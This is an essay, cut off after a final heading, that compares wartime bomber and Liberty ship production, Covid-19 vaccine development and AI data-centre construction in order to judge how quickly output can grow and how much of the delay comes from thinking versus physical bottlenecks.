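Ford's plant at Willow Run in Michigan was the most ambitious attempt to build bombers the way cars were built. It made the B-24, a four-engine bomber designed by Consolidated. Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941. According to the Ann Arbor District Library, 900 people worked day and night to design the tooling, which included more than 30,000 metal-stamping dies, the number needed for eight or nine car model changes.

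The Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment* lists the B-24s that the military accepted from Willow Run and from Consolidated's own factory in San Diego.

| Year | Willow Run | San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–41 | 0 | 176 |
| 1942 | 24 | 1,123 |
| 1943 | 1,291 | 2,345 |
| 1944 | 3,991 | 2,450 |
| 1945 (to August) | 1,486 | 631 |
| Total | 6,792 | 6,725 |

Willow Run was far more productive than San Diego by 1944, but because it started late, the two plants finished the war with almost the same number of complete bombers. By December 1943, despite Ford's enormous investment, Willow Run had produced about a third as many complete B-24s as San Diego. It also made 1,893 kits during the war for other factories to assemble, according to the Kassel Mission Historical Society's *B-24 Liberator Production Pool 1940-1945*.

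Part of the delay came from the tooling. Ford's dies were worth their cost only if the design stayed the same, but the government kept changing the B-24 in response to combat experience. According to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, each change meant slow and expensive alterations to the assembly line. The Army therefore let factories build a standard plane and had separate modification centres adapt it for the desert, the Arctic or submarine hunting. This kept the lines moving, but the centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak, which offset some of the labour saved in the factories.

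Ford also struggled to keep workers. The plant stood in farmland with few amenities, and an account from Michigan Tech says many people left for better opportunities in nearby Detroit. *Delay In Willow Run Production*, a newspaper report from February 1943, says that Edsel Ford, the company's president, told visiting senators that over 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, about half of them for the armed forces. The plant then employed 30,000. The senators blamed the low output on the shortage of workers and the design changes. Housing eventually improved with the addition of a thousand trailers and then a new settlement, Willow Village. The village could house more than 15,000 people, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*.

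Edsel Ford expected his company's plant to make 20 bombers a day before the end of 1943. The plant reached about one an hour at its peak, but it averaged 11 complete bombers a day in 1944.

The 900 tool designers equalled about 3 per cent of the plant's workforce in early 1943. That is a rough estimate, by headcount, of how much of the work was thinking, and it leaves out managers and the engineers who had already designed the bomber. The schedule depended on design more than this share suggests, because the presses could not stamp parts until the dies were made. According to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, William Knudsen, the former General Motors president who helped direct government war production, expected such programmes to need 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output. Willow Run came close to that timetable. Twenty months after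 Ford broke ground, it had delivered only 24 planes, and its best year began 12 months later.

### Machine tools, metals and managers

The first widespread bottleneck was machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into precise shapes. Factories needed them to make almost everything else, including more machine tools. The small, specialised firms that built them could not expand easily. In the spring of 1941, Ford and three other engine makers were behind on deliveries because they lacked tools. After Pearl Harbor, the government pooled common types and assigned them where they were needed most urgently. The aircraft industry had most of the tools it needed by the end of 1942, and the country had a substantial surplus by the middle of 1943.

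Aluminium then became the main worry. Some manufacturers hoarded it while others ran short. In January 1942 Robert Lovett, a senior War Department official, protested that the Navy was still using aluminium for ships' kitchens and soda fountains. An earlier scheme, the Production Requirements Plan, had let each producer apply for materials separately, and Time reported that bureaucratic procedures had made it unworkable.

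Its replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, rationed steel, copper and aluminium. Nearly every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so whoever rationed them could control the rest of the programme. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) set out how manufacturers should draw up bills of materials, which list the metal needed for each product. Fourteen agencies, including the Army, the Navy and the Office of Civilian Supply, could then claim metal for their programmes. The Board gave each agency a quarterly allotment to divide among its contractors, who passed shares on to their own suppliers. An agency that wanted more bombers than its aluminium allotment allowed had to give up something else.

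The plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943). After that summer, aluminium seldom limited aircraft production. Better ways of shaping the metal also helped. The plan came too late to explain most of the growth in aircraft production, because factories had already delivered 6,203 planes in March 1943, about two thirds as many as in the peak month a year later.

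Managers were scarce as well. The five leading makers of airframes (aircraft without their engines) employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each five years later. A study cited in the official history concludes that the time companies needed to build up their management was one of the main limits on the expansion. The chairman of the Aircraft Production Board also blamed management for delays in March 1943, while the Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials. If the chairman was right, more thinking would have removed part of the delay even in factories that already had buildings and metal.

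### The learning curve

Factories usually need less labour for each unit as they make more of them. Engineers describe this regular fall with a learning curve:

cost of unit n = c × n^(−b)

Here c is the money or hours of labour needed for the first unit, and b measures how quickly the amount needed per unit falls. Each time n doubles, that amount is multiplied by 2^(−b). If every doubling cuts labour by 20 per cent, then 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. The second unit takes 80 per cent of the labour of the first, the fourth 64 per cent, the eighth 51 per cent and the thousandth about 11 per cent. The factory then has to make another thousand units to cut the labour per unit by another 20 per cent.

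Productivity rose faster than this at Boeing's Seattle plant, which made the B-17 bomber. Counting from the start of 1940, the plant had built about 1,460 B-17s by the end of 1942 and about 3,800 by the end of 1943. If the labour for each plane had fallen by 20 per cent with every doubling of total output, it would have dropped from 35,400 hours to about 26,000 during 1943. By January 1944 it had dropped to 18,600. Either Boeing's workers learned unusually quickly, or something besides the number of planes already built was reducing the labour.

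### Liberty ships

Economists have looked for that other cause in the records of the Liberty ships, cargo ships that 16 American yards built to a single design. The yards delivered 2,580 in four years. Workers welded large sections together on land and cranes lifted them onto the hull, so each ship spent less time in the assembly berth.

Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, gives figures for the four largest yards.

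| Yard | Days for first ship | Days for last ship | Labour for first ship (hours) | Labour for last ship (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 273 | 48 | 1,735,000 | 475,000 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 159 | 27 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 244 | 40 | 1,199,000 | 465,000 |
| Oregon | 253 | 25 | 1,058,000 | 530,000 |

Richmond's shipyard built the Liberty ship *Robert E. Peary* in record time, launching it less than five days after laying the keel and delivering it within a week. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* calls such feats propaganda exercises, and the yard's next fastest ship took 25 days.

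Calship's first ship took nine months to build and as much labour as about 930 people working 48 hours a week for that time. Its last took seven weeks and the labour of about 1,440 people working the same hours. The yard therefore saved time both by needing fewer hours of work per ship and by putting more people on each ship at once.

An earlier study had found that labour per ship fell by 12 to 24 per cent with each doubling of a yard's output, and economists came to treat this as unusually clean evidence of learning from experience. Thompson found in the archives that the yards had changed a great deal as they built more ships. Calship laid its first keel while much of the yard was still under construction. Its original building berths and the facilities around them accounted for only a third of the spending the government eventually authorised there. The rest paid for additions such as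 bigger cranes, more welding equipment and larger areas for making sections. Because the equipment and the number of finished ships grew together, a calculation that left out the equipment attributed the gains from both to experience.

Some of the speed also came from worse workmanship. Yards paid bonuses for fast welding, supervision was poor, and more than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous. Ships built with less labour were more likely to crack.

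In the working paper, Thompson concluded that changes in equipment, quality and a few other factors explained virtually all of Calship's gains. He was more cautious in the version published under the same title (Thompson 2001), where he reported that accounting for equipment substantially changes estimates of learning, and that part of the gain came at the expense of quality. Experience may also have shown managers which equipment to buy, although Thompson argues that the big purchases were direct responses to new orders.

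### From car factories to robots

People forecasting robot production now often cite wartime factory conversion as a precedent. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated in *How quickly could robots scale up?* how many humanoid robots converted car factories could make once the robots could do many physical jobs. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and converted factories produce half as much weight as before, they could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years, though possibly much longer.

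Five years is a reasonable time for the conversion itself. American car companies began taking on aircraft work in the second half of 1940, and aircraft output peaked in March 1944.

The quantity is much harder to believe. When Todd wrote *How quickly could robots scale up*, manufacturers were making perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year, so reaching a billion a year within five years would require tenfold growth every year. American aircraft output never grew more than 3.2-fold in a year. Heavy bomber output grew 8.2-fold in 1942, but from only 313 planes, and it grew 3.7-fold the next year. In a comment on the essay on the forum LessWrong, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a wartime effort might manage tenfold annual growth. Todd replied that American industry had not quite achieved that in the war.

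Weight may also be a poor guide to what a car factory could make, since Todd's assumptions imply more than nine robots for every car. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares floor space instead. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, and the paper estimates 0.09 humanoids per square foot from the plans of one American robot factory. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year. One factory's plans are weak evidence, and wartime plants produced more per square foot than their planners had expected, but robot makers would need to increase output per square foot roughly tenfold to reach Todd's total.

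The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. They think strong demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030. A reducer shortage would then resemble the machine-tool shortage, which was severe for about two years and then turned into a surplus.

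They also estimate that refitting an American car plant would take 6 to 10 months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. That allows three years of growth, while Todd's figure of one billion allows five. If output tripled in each of the two additional years, the upper estimate of 10 million would grow to 90 million, less than a tenth of Todd's figure.

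Todd also expects robot prices to follow a 20 per cent learning curve, falling from about $100,000 to $10,000 each if manufacturers make a thousand times as many. Thompson's findings suggest that the fall would depend partly on how much manufacturers invested in better equipment, and that buyers should check whether quality had fallen too.

These production estimates assume that people manage the work and that robots do not yet help to build more robots. Todd guesses that a superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. The war gives some support for the lower end of that range, because designing dies, allocating aluminium and managing huge new workforces were partly problems of thinking. But on 1 January 1942, when the Martin company's bomber plant in Omaha was due to be fully equipped, it had half its machine tools. A better manager in Omaha could have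 rearranged the work, but would still have had to wait for another company to build the missing tools.

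## Covid-19 vaccines

Like the bomber plant in Omaha, the American biotechnology company Moderna had a finished design, for a Covid-19 vaccine, long before it could make large quantities. Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had finalised the sequence of their vaccine. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Making the vaccine, testing it and reviewing the results took nearly all of the eleven months between the sharing of the virus's sequence and the authorisation.

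### From genome to injection

A Moderna press release (2020) gives the dates up to the first injection, on 16 March. Phase 2, a trial of safety and immune response in 600 people, began on 29 May (*Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19*). Phase 3, the large trial to test whether the vaccine prevents illness, began on 27 July (*Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies after vaccination*). Moderna applied for authorisation on 30 November.

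| Stage | Days | Share of time to authorisation | Share of time to vaccinating half the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sequence | 2 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Making the first batch | 25 | 7% | 4% |
| Checking and shipping it, preparing the first trial | 38 | 11% | 6% |
| First injection to start of phase 3 | 133 | 39% | 20% |
| Phase 3 to application | 126 | 37% | 19% |
| Regulators' review | 18 | 5% | 3% |
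| Authorisation to half the world's population | 317 | | 48% |

Nobody recorded when each adult was first offered a dose, so the last row counts doses received. By the end of October 2021, about half of the world's people, and roughly two thirds of its adults, had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. Moderna shipped about 800 million doses in 2021, while people received about 9 billion doses in total, so this stage depended mostly on other companies.

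If designing the vaccine had taken no time, authorisation would have come two days sooner, making the whole process 1.006 times as fast. People also did plenty of thinking in the later stages, when they planned trials and analysed results, but most of the time in those stages went on waiting for processes in factories or human bodies.

### Why the design took two days

A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine carries genetic instructions that the recipient's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Moderna's vaccine has instructions for the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells. As *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* explains, manufacturers can start as soon as they know the virus's genetic sequence, and they don't need the chicken eggs used to grow most flu vaccine. For a new virus, they can keep the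 process and change the instructions.

The technology behind mRNA vaccines took decades to develop. Ordinary mRNA breaks down quickly and provokes inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that replacing one of its building blocks with a modified version largely prevented the inflammation. Other researchers developed lipid nanoparticles, tiny balls of fat that protect the mRNA and carry it into cells. The spike protein posed a separate problem, because it changes shape when the virus enters a cell and the best antibodies recognise its earlier shape. By 2017, scientists studying MERS, a related virus, had found two small changes that hold the protein in that shape. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Development Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* describes how this established design allowed manufacturing to begin immediately in 2020.

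Moderna also had experience developing vaccines. Its Covid-19 vaccine was its tenth against an infectious disease to enter trials, and more than 1,400 people had taken part in trials of the earlier ones. It also had its own plant in Massachusetts. But no regulator had yet approved any mRNA product.

The vaccine took about 15 years counting from the 2005 discovery, and the 342 days from genome to authorisation were only 6 per cent of that. Most of the thinking happened before those 342 days, alongside laboratory work and long periods when few funders were interested. A genome alone would not have been enough. Scientists have had the HIV genome since 1985, but they still had no effective vaccine against the virus when Covid-19 arrived.

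### Factories before results

The materials for an mRNA vaccine weigh very little. A Moderna dose contained 100 micrograms of mRNA and about 2 milligrams of lipids, so a billion doses needed 100 kilograms of mRNA and about two tonnes of lipids. *mRNA technology as one of the promising platforms* describes the four ingredients of the nanoparticles that carry the mRNA. The main difficulty was purity, because before 2020 few firms made the specialised ingredients to the standard needed for injection, or in more than small amounts.

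Vaccine makers were also competing for the same filters and disposable plastic bags. FDAnews, a trade publication, reports that one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had previously shipped within a week. Putting the vaccine into sterile vials required more equipment, and Moderna hired Catalent in the United States and ROVI in Spain to fill the vials, according to Moderna's *Phase 3 study being conducted in collaboration with NIH and BARDA* (2020). Trained workers were also scarce. Citeline's *How Operation Warp Speed Helps Clear Obstacles To COVID-19 Vaccine Production* reports that military staff filled in for missing quality-control workers.

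Operation Warp Speed was the American government's programme to get round these problems. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes it as a partnership between the health and defence departments. The programme gave vaccine makers priority for 18 supply contracts, and Army engineers supervised the expansion of factories.

Most importantly, the US government paid for capacity before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A company would normally wait for good trial results before building a large plant, because a failed vaccine would leave the plant idle. In April 2020, a month after the first trial injection, the government promised Moderna up to $483 million. The money supported later trials and larger production at Moderna and its partner Lonza (Moderna, *Phase 2 study expected to enroll 600 participants*, 2020). In August the government ordered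 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion.

Moderna had roughly 20 million doses ready for the United States by the end of 2020, a little over eight months after the April award. The first phase 3 results came on 16 November. If Moderna had waited for them before expanding production, and then taken the same eight months, those doses would have arrived in July 2021. By this rough estimate, paying early saved seven months, far more than designing the vaccine faster could have. It also led to some waste. Warp Speed backed six vaccines, much as Groves had backed several ways of making bomb material, and two of the six never reached the American public.

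Small changes also eased the pressure on existing factories without requiring new ones. In April 2021 American regulators let Moderna put up to 15 doses in a vial instead of 10, which cut the number of vials to fill by up to a third. Britain had decided in December 2020 to delay second doses by up to 12 weeks, so that nearly twice as many people could have a first dose in the early months. That delay went beyond what the trials had tested.

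### Who got the doses

Rich countries ordered early and received most of the first supplies. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion, partly because India, home of its largest supplier, halted exports in March to vaccinate its own people. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's population had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

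As with polio vaccine in Pakistan, a larger supply of Covid-19 vaccines could not make up for a lack of trust. In the United States, the bottleneck moved within months from production to people's willingness to be vaccinated. Vaccinators were giving more than 3 million doses a day in mid-April 2021, when every adult became eligible, but only about half a million a day by July, with plenty of vaccine in stock. In polls that year, about one American adult in seven said they would definitely refuse. South Africa asked manufacturers to delay deliveries in November 2021, although only about a third of its adults had completed their vaccination.

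### How much of the delay was a choice

Biology set a minimum length for the trials. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and their immune systems needed about two more weeks to respond fully, so each trial needed at least 42 days. Slides from Moderna (2020) show that phase 3 could not begin until phase 1 had produced results from after the second dose. The two trials therefore needed at least 84 days in total, about a quarter of the time to authorisation.

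The longer wait in phase 3 was for people to fall ill. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that 30,420 volunteers at 99 centres received either the vaccine or a placebo injection with no active ingredient. In the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group caught Covid-19 with symptoms. The groups were the same size, so the vaccine prevented about 1 − 11/185, or 94 per cent, of cases. The trial had to be so large because only 1.2 per cent of the placebo group fell ill.

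In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus. The bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed this for Covid-19 in March 2020. A challenge trial might need only about a hundred people and could finish in 8 to 10 weeks, whereas phase 3 took 18 weeks. Tens of thousands of people signed up as willing to take part.

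Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment to offer if a volunteer became seriously ill, and that results from healthy young adults might not apply to older people. Regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people. Supporters could point out that people were also harmed in the ordinary trial, where 30 people in the placebo group became severely ill and one died. Much of the ethical dispute is over how much it matters that the researchers had not infected them.

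The practical objection to exposing volunteers to the virus was that researchers would first have to make a pure stock of it and find a safe dose. Britain funded this work in October 2020 and exposed its first volunteers in March 2021. None of the 36 became seriously ill, but vaccination was already well under way. If a government had started in March 2020 and taken equally long, researchers could have exposed vaccinated volunteers in August or September. The first results might then have come about six weeks earlier, or less if the right dose had been hard to find. Few vaccine doses existed in the early autumn, but they could have gone to the oldest people before the winter wave.

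By 16 November 2020, Moderna's trial had clearly shown that its vaccine worked. Of the 95 volunteers who had fallen ill with Covid-19, 90 were in the placebo group. Regulators authorised the vaccine 32 days later because they had asked for a median of two months of safety data after the second dose. They had good reasons for the rule, since serious side effects usually appear within weeks and many people distrusted a vaccine made so quickly. But they still chose to accept a month of deaths in exchange for more certainty.

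Of the 342 days, designing the vaccine took two, producing the first batch and getting it into a volunteer took 63, waiting for immune responses took at least 84, and further checks after the vaccine had evidently worked took 32. The remaining 161 days can't be assigned to a single cause, since they went on recruitment, dose selection, larger-scale production and waiting for infections. Waiting for infections was necessary only because challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, had been ruled out.

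### Amodei's forecast

Amodei uses the Covid-19 vaccines as evidence in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay that introduced his idea of "marginal returns to intelligence". He imagines "powerful AI" that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. He expects that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, biology and medicine will make the progress that human scientists would have made in 50 to 100 years.

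Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. If most such discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI researchers could pursue them in parallel and make them ten times as fast. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments must follow others.

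The long history of mRNA research supports the claim about discoveries. Better judgement about which research to fund could plausibly have produced a vaccine technology years sooner. After January 2020, some of Amodei's five limiting factors mattered much more than others.

The speed of the outside world set the 84 days that immune responses took, and the missing data had to come from infections in phase 3. Complexity limited what anyone could learn from the trial. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 5,000. Heart inflammation, which is rarer than that and mainly affects young men, became apparent only after millions of injections. Human constraints delayed authorisation and then slowed distribution even more. Physical law hardly mattered, apart from the need to keep mRNA frozen.

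Amodei does not list manufacturing separately, although it fits loosely under the speed of the outside world. He argues that medicines, unlike many other technologies, generally reach people once they exist. Half of the world's people received a Covid-19 vaccine dose within a year, which supports his argument, but the poorest countries waited much longer.

Amodei also writes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and arguably should have taken about two. Nine months is the time from Moderna's first injection to authorisation. Two months from that injection would have been mid-May 2020, less than three weeks after the end of the 42 days needed for dosing and immune response. Only a challenge trial with the virus already prepared could have been completed in that time, and Moderna's factories would have had almost no vaccine to ship.

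Covid-19 boosters could later be authorised faster because researchers had compared volunteers' antibody levels with their risk of infection in phase 3, and found that antibodies predicted protection. At the end of June 2022, American regulators asked for a booster against new variants. They accepted antibody results from a similar booster and authorised the new one 62 days later. They didn't need another trial of 30,000 people because the earlier one had shown that they could rely on antibody levels.

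Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect an effect. He later suggested that trials might take one year. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues in response that he confuses a drug's chance of success, now about 10 per cent for drugs entering trials, with the speed of the trial. A better molecule does not speed up recruitment or shorten follow-up. Moderna's trial supports both sides. The vaccine's large effect was obvious after 95 cases, but the safety follow-up took as long as it would have for a weaker vaccine.

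Recruitment, at least, can go faster. Moderna enrolled its 30,000 volunteers in under three months, with public funding and widespread fear of the virus. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic's head of life sciences said in October 2025 that AI could not speed up clinical trials. *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was supplying its AI to ICON, which runs clinical trials, and was saying that enrolment problems delay up to 80 per cent of trials.

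Amodei told the health news site STAT in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the AI's abilities, scientists' skill in using it and the infrastructure around research. He still repeated his forecast's original figures in August, Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports.

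The essay's timeline began with the arrival of powerful AI, but Amodei's later forecasts start from the present. In September he said that curing most diseases in the next 5 to 10 years was possible, as reported by Mion (2026) in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. In a November video for investors, he gave AI less than ten years to deal with cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*. These forecasts agree with the essay's only if powerful AI is already here or very close.

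A new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which would still leave three of the ten years for discovery, and Moderna's vaccine needed only nine months. MIT Technology Review therefore went too far in calling the shorter deadline impossible because of testing time (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). But Moderna's trial was faster because Covid-19 was common and made people ill within days of infection. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to follow people for years to see who develops the disease, unless scientists find an early sign that predicts it as well as antibodies predicted protection from Covid-19.

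## Building the data centres that AI runs on

AI depends on factories and power stations because it runs in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips and the machinery to power and cool them. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in data centres and their equipment reached 1.4 per cent of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. Since mid-2024 the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, only slightly slower than American aircraft output grew in 1942.

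### A site in Texas

Abilene, Texas, has the first data centre of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The developer Crusoe put up the buildings, and Oracle owns the chips. The dates, power and costs below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Date | Months since land clearing | Buildings running | Power for computing (megawatts) | Total cost (billions of dollars) |
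|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| September 2025 | 16 | 1 | 103 | 3.9 |
| December 2025 | 19 | 2 | 206 | 7.8 |
| May 2026 | 24 | 4 | 412 | 15.6 |
| September 2026 | 27 | 6 | 618 | 23.4 |
| November 2026 | 29 | 8 | 824 | 31.2 |

Epoch AI worked out these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. Nobody has announced a date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI assumed they would take as long as an earlier building took from the same stage. Once finished, the site will be able to draw about as much power as the city of San Diego uses on average.

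This was very fast, but slower than the builders had planned. In March 2025, Crusoe expected the first two buildings to have power in the first half of that year (Crusoe, 2025). It planned to build the third between March 2025 and March 2026, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025). Epoch AI thinks the third building was running by late May, but *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the energy research firm Cleanview, reports that it was still not online in June.

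The state filing lists the third building's cost as $292 million, about 7.5 per cent of the $3.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a finished building. Most of the rest must go on chips and on equipment for power and cooling. The price of the chips includes the work of designing them, so these figures don't show how much of the site's cost pays for intellectual work.

The first building also had a head start because the site had a 200-megawatt substation, in place since 2022. Developers had originally planned to mine cryptocurrency there, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). That substation, enlarged in 2024, could supply the first two buildings. A second substation, five times as large, did not look complete until July 2026. The 16 months from bare land to a working building therefore leave out much of the work of connecting it to the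 grid.

About 2,000 people worked at Abilene each day in March 2025. The number later passed 5,600, according to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025). If the site averaged 4,000 workers over the 29 months, construction took nearly 10,000 person-years, about a twentieth of Ord's estimate for the Manhattan Project. This figure excludes the people who made the chips, turbines and transformers elsewhere.

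### What builders wait for

An AI chip needs a leading-edge factory to print its circuits, fast memory to supply it with data, and a difficult process called advanced packaging to join the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints most of these chips and does much of the packaging, while three companies make nearly all of the memory. If any of these stages falls behind, finished parts from the others sit unused. Supply has still grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that by late 2025 manufacturers had delivered the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022, worldwide.

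Electrical equipment has become harder to get. A gas turbine burns gas to drive a generator, a step-up transformer raises the voltage so the electricity can travel along power lines, and a breaker cuts off the current during a fault.

| Item | Recent wait | Earlier wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | 6 years on average in the US (2026) | about 2 years (2021) |
| Smaller gas turbine | 18 to 36 months (2026) | |
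| Step-up transformer | more than 160 weeks (early 2026) | 143 weeks (2024) |
| High-voltage breaker | 125 weeks (late 2025) | 77 weeks (2023) |
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | 2 years (2022) |

The six-year average is from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reported in cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*. The other turbine figures are from The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. The transformer and breaker figures are from Balaraman's Reuters report, *Les compagnies d'électricité américaines se démènent pour s'approvisionner en matériel*, and the grid figures are from Cleanview.

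Most of a three-year wait for a transformer is spent in a queue. Building one takes only three to six months, even though the largest weigh hundreds of tonnes and are made to order, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in CNews' *Парадокс века* (2026). More factories would therefore shorten the wait a great deal, but they would need more of the special steel used in transformer cores, which only one American company makes, according to The National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. Skilled workers are also scarce.

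Manufacturers are expanding, but slowly compared with demand. Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by half by 2030. GE Vernova has a turbine backlog of 116 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts) and is taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). The world's factories can make 60 to 70 gigawatts of gas turbines a year. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect that to reach 111 gigawatts by 2030, when they think customers will want 129.

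This shortage resulted partly from manufacturers' decisions. Cleanview reports that the three big turbine makers at first declined to expand much because a boom in the early 2000s had ended badly for them. American aircraft companies hesitated to expand in 1940 for the same reason, until the government took on most of the risk. In February 2026, Wood Mackenzie expected turbine waits to begin falling by 2027 as new factories opened. But *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect transformer supply to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030. Data centres could account for up to two thirds of the gap, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026).

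The queue for grid connections overstates how much power data centres will need. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that more than 1,800 projects in the state, about 90 per cent of them data centres, have asked for a total of 474 gigawatts. Wood Mackenzie expects all the data centres in the United States to need 110 gigawatts in 2030, up from about 24 now. Most of the Texan requests must therefore be speculative, but grid operators still have to sort the serious ones from the rest.

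Electricians and other skilled workers can move to where the work is. According to Construction Digest, one contractor had about 1,800 of them at Abilene at the peak and brought people from 37 states to its sites in West Texas. This helps a single company more than the country, since a worker who goes to Abilene leaves a vacancy somewhere else.

### Generating power on site

Some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by building their own power plants. Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt gas plant at Abilene, and Texas approved it six days later. Because large turbines took years to arrive, Crusoe bought smaller ones derived from aircraft engines. Construction took 13 months, from December 2024 to January 2026, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Other developers have ordered ship engines and fuel cells, and a market has developed for used turbines. One used pair sold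 for $12.5 million, about a third of the price of new ones, which would have taken five years to arrive.

Building this fast is expensive. A data centre without its chips typically costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive told students that the company's data centre cost $19.2 billion, including its gas plants. Turbine prices, which had reached about $3,000 per kilowatt ($3 billion per gigawatt) by March 2026, would explain only about a third of the difference. An OpenAI engineer described Crusoe's approach as "fail and iterate" and said it had not been cheap. In its first winter, the site went offline for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment.

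Cleanview doubts that OpenAI's strategy saved time. Amazon began a grid-powered data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at around the same time. New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when OpenAI's Abilene site had about a fifth as much. However, Abilene is a poor test of on-site power because it draws mainly on the grid. Its gas plant is intended as a backup, and its first two buildings could run from the old substation. New Carlisle does show that the grid can be faster where a utility has power to offer. In Ohio, the largest utility had so many requests for power that it stopped accepting new ones.

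A private power plant also needs its own approvals. In March 2026 New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45-gigawatt Stargate site. In New Jersey, the developers of a data centre for Microsoft had ordered ship engines but could not get an air permit. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre ran 59 gas turbines without permits and polluted majority-Black communities in Mississippi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

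Delays can also make a data centre less worth building. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene in March 2026 after financing talks failed, but *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a report that the main reason was power, which would not be ready for about a year. By then Nvidia would be selling a much better chip. Microsoft took over the project, which came with a 900-megawatt gas plant.

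### How large a national project could be

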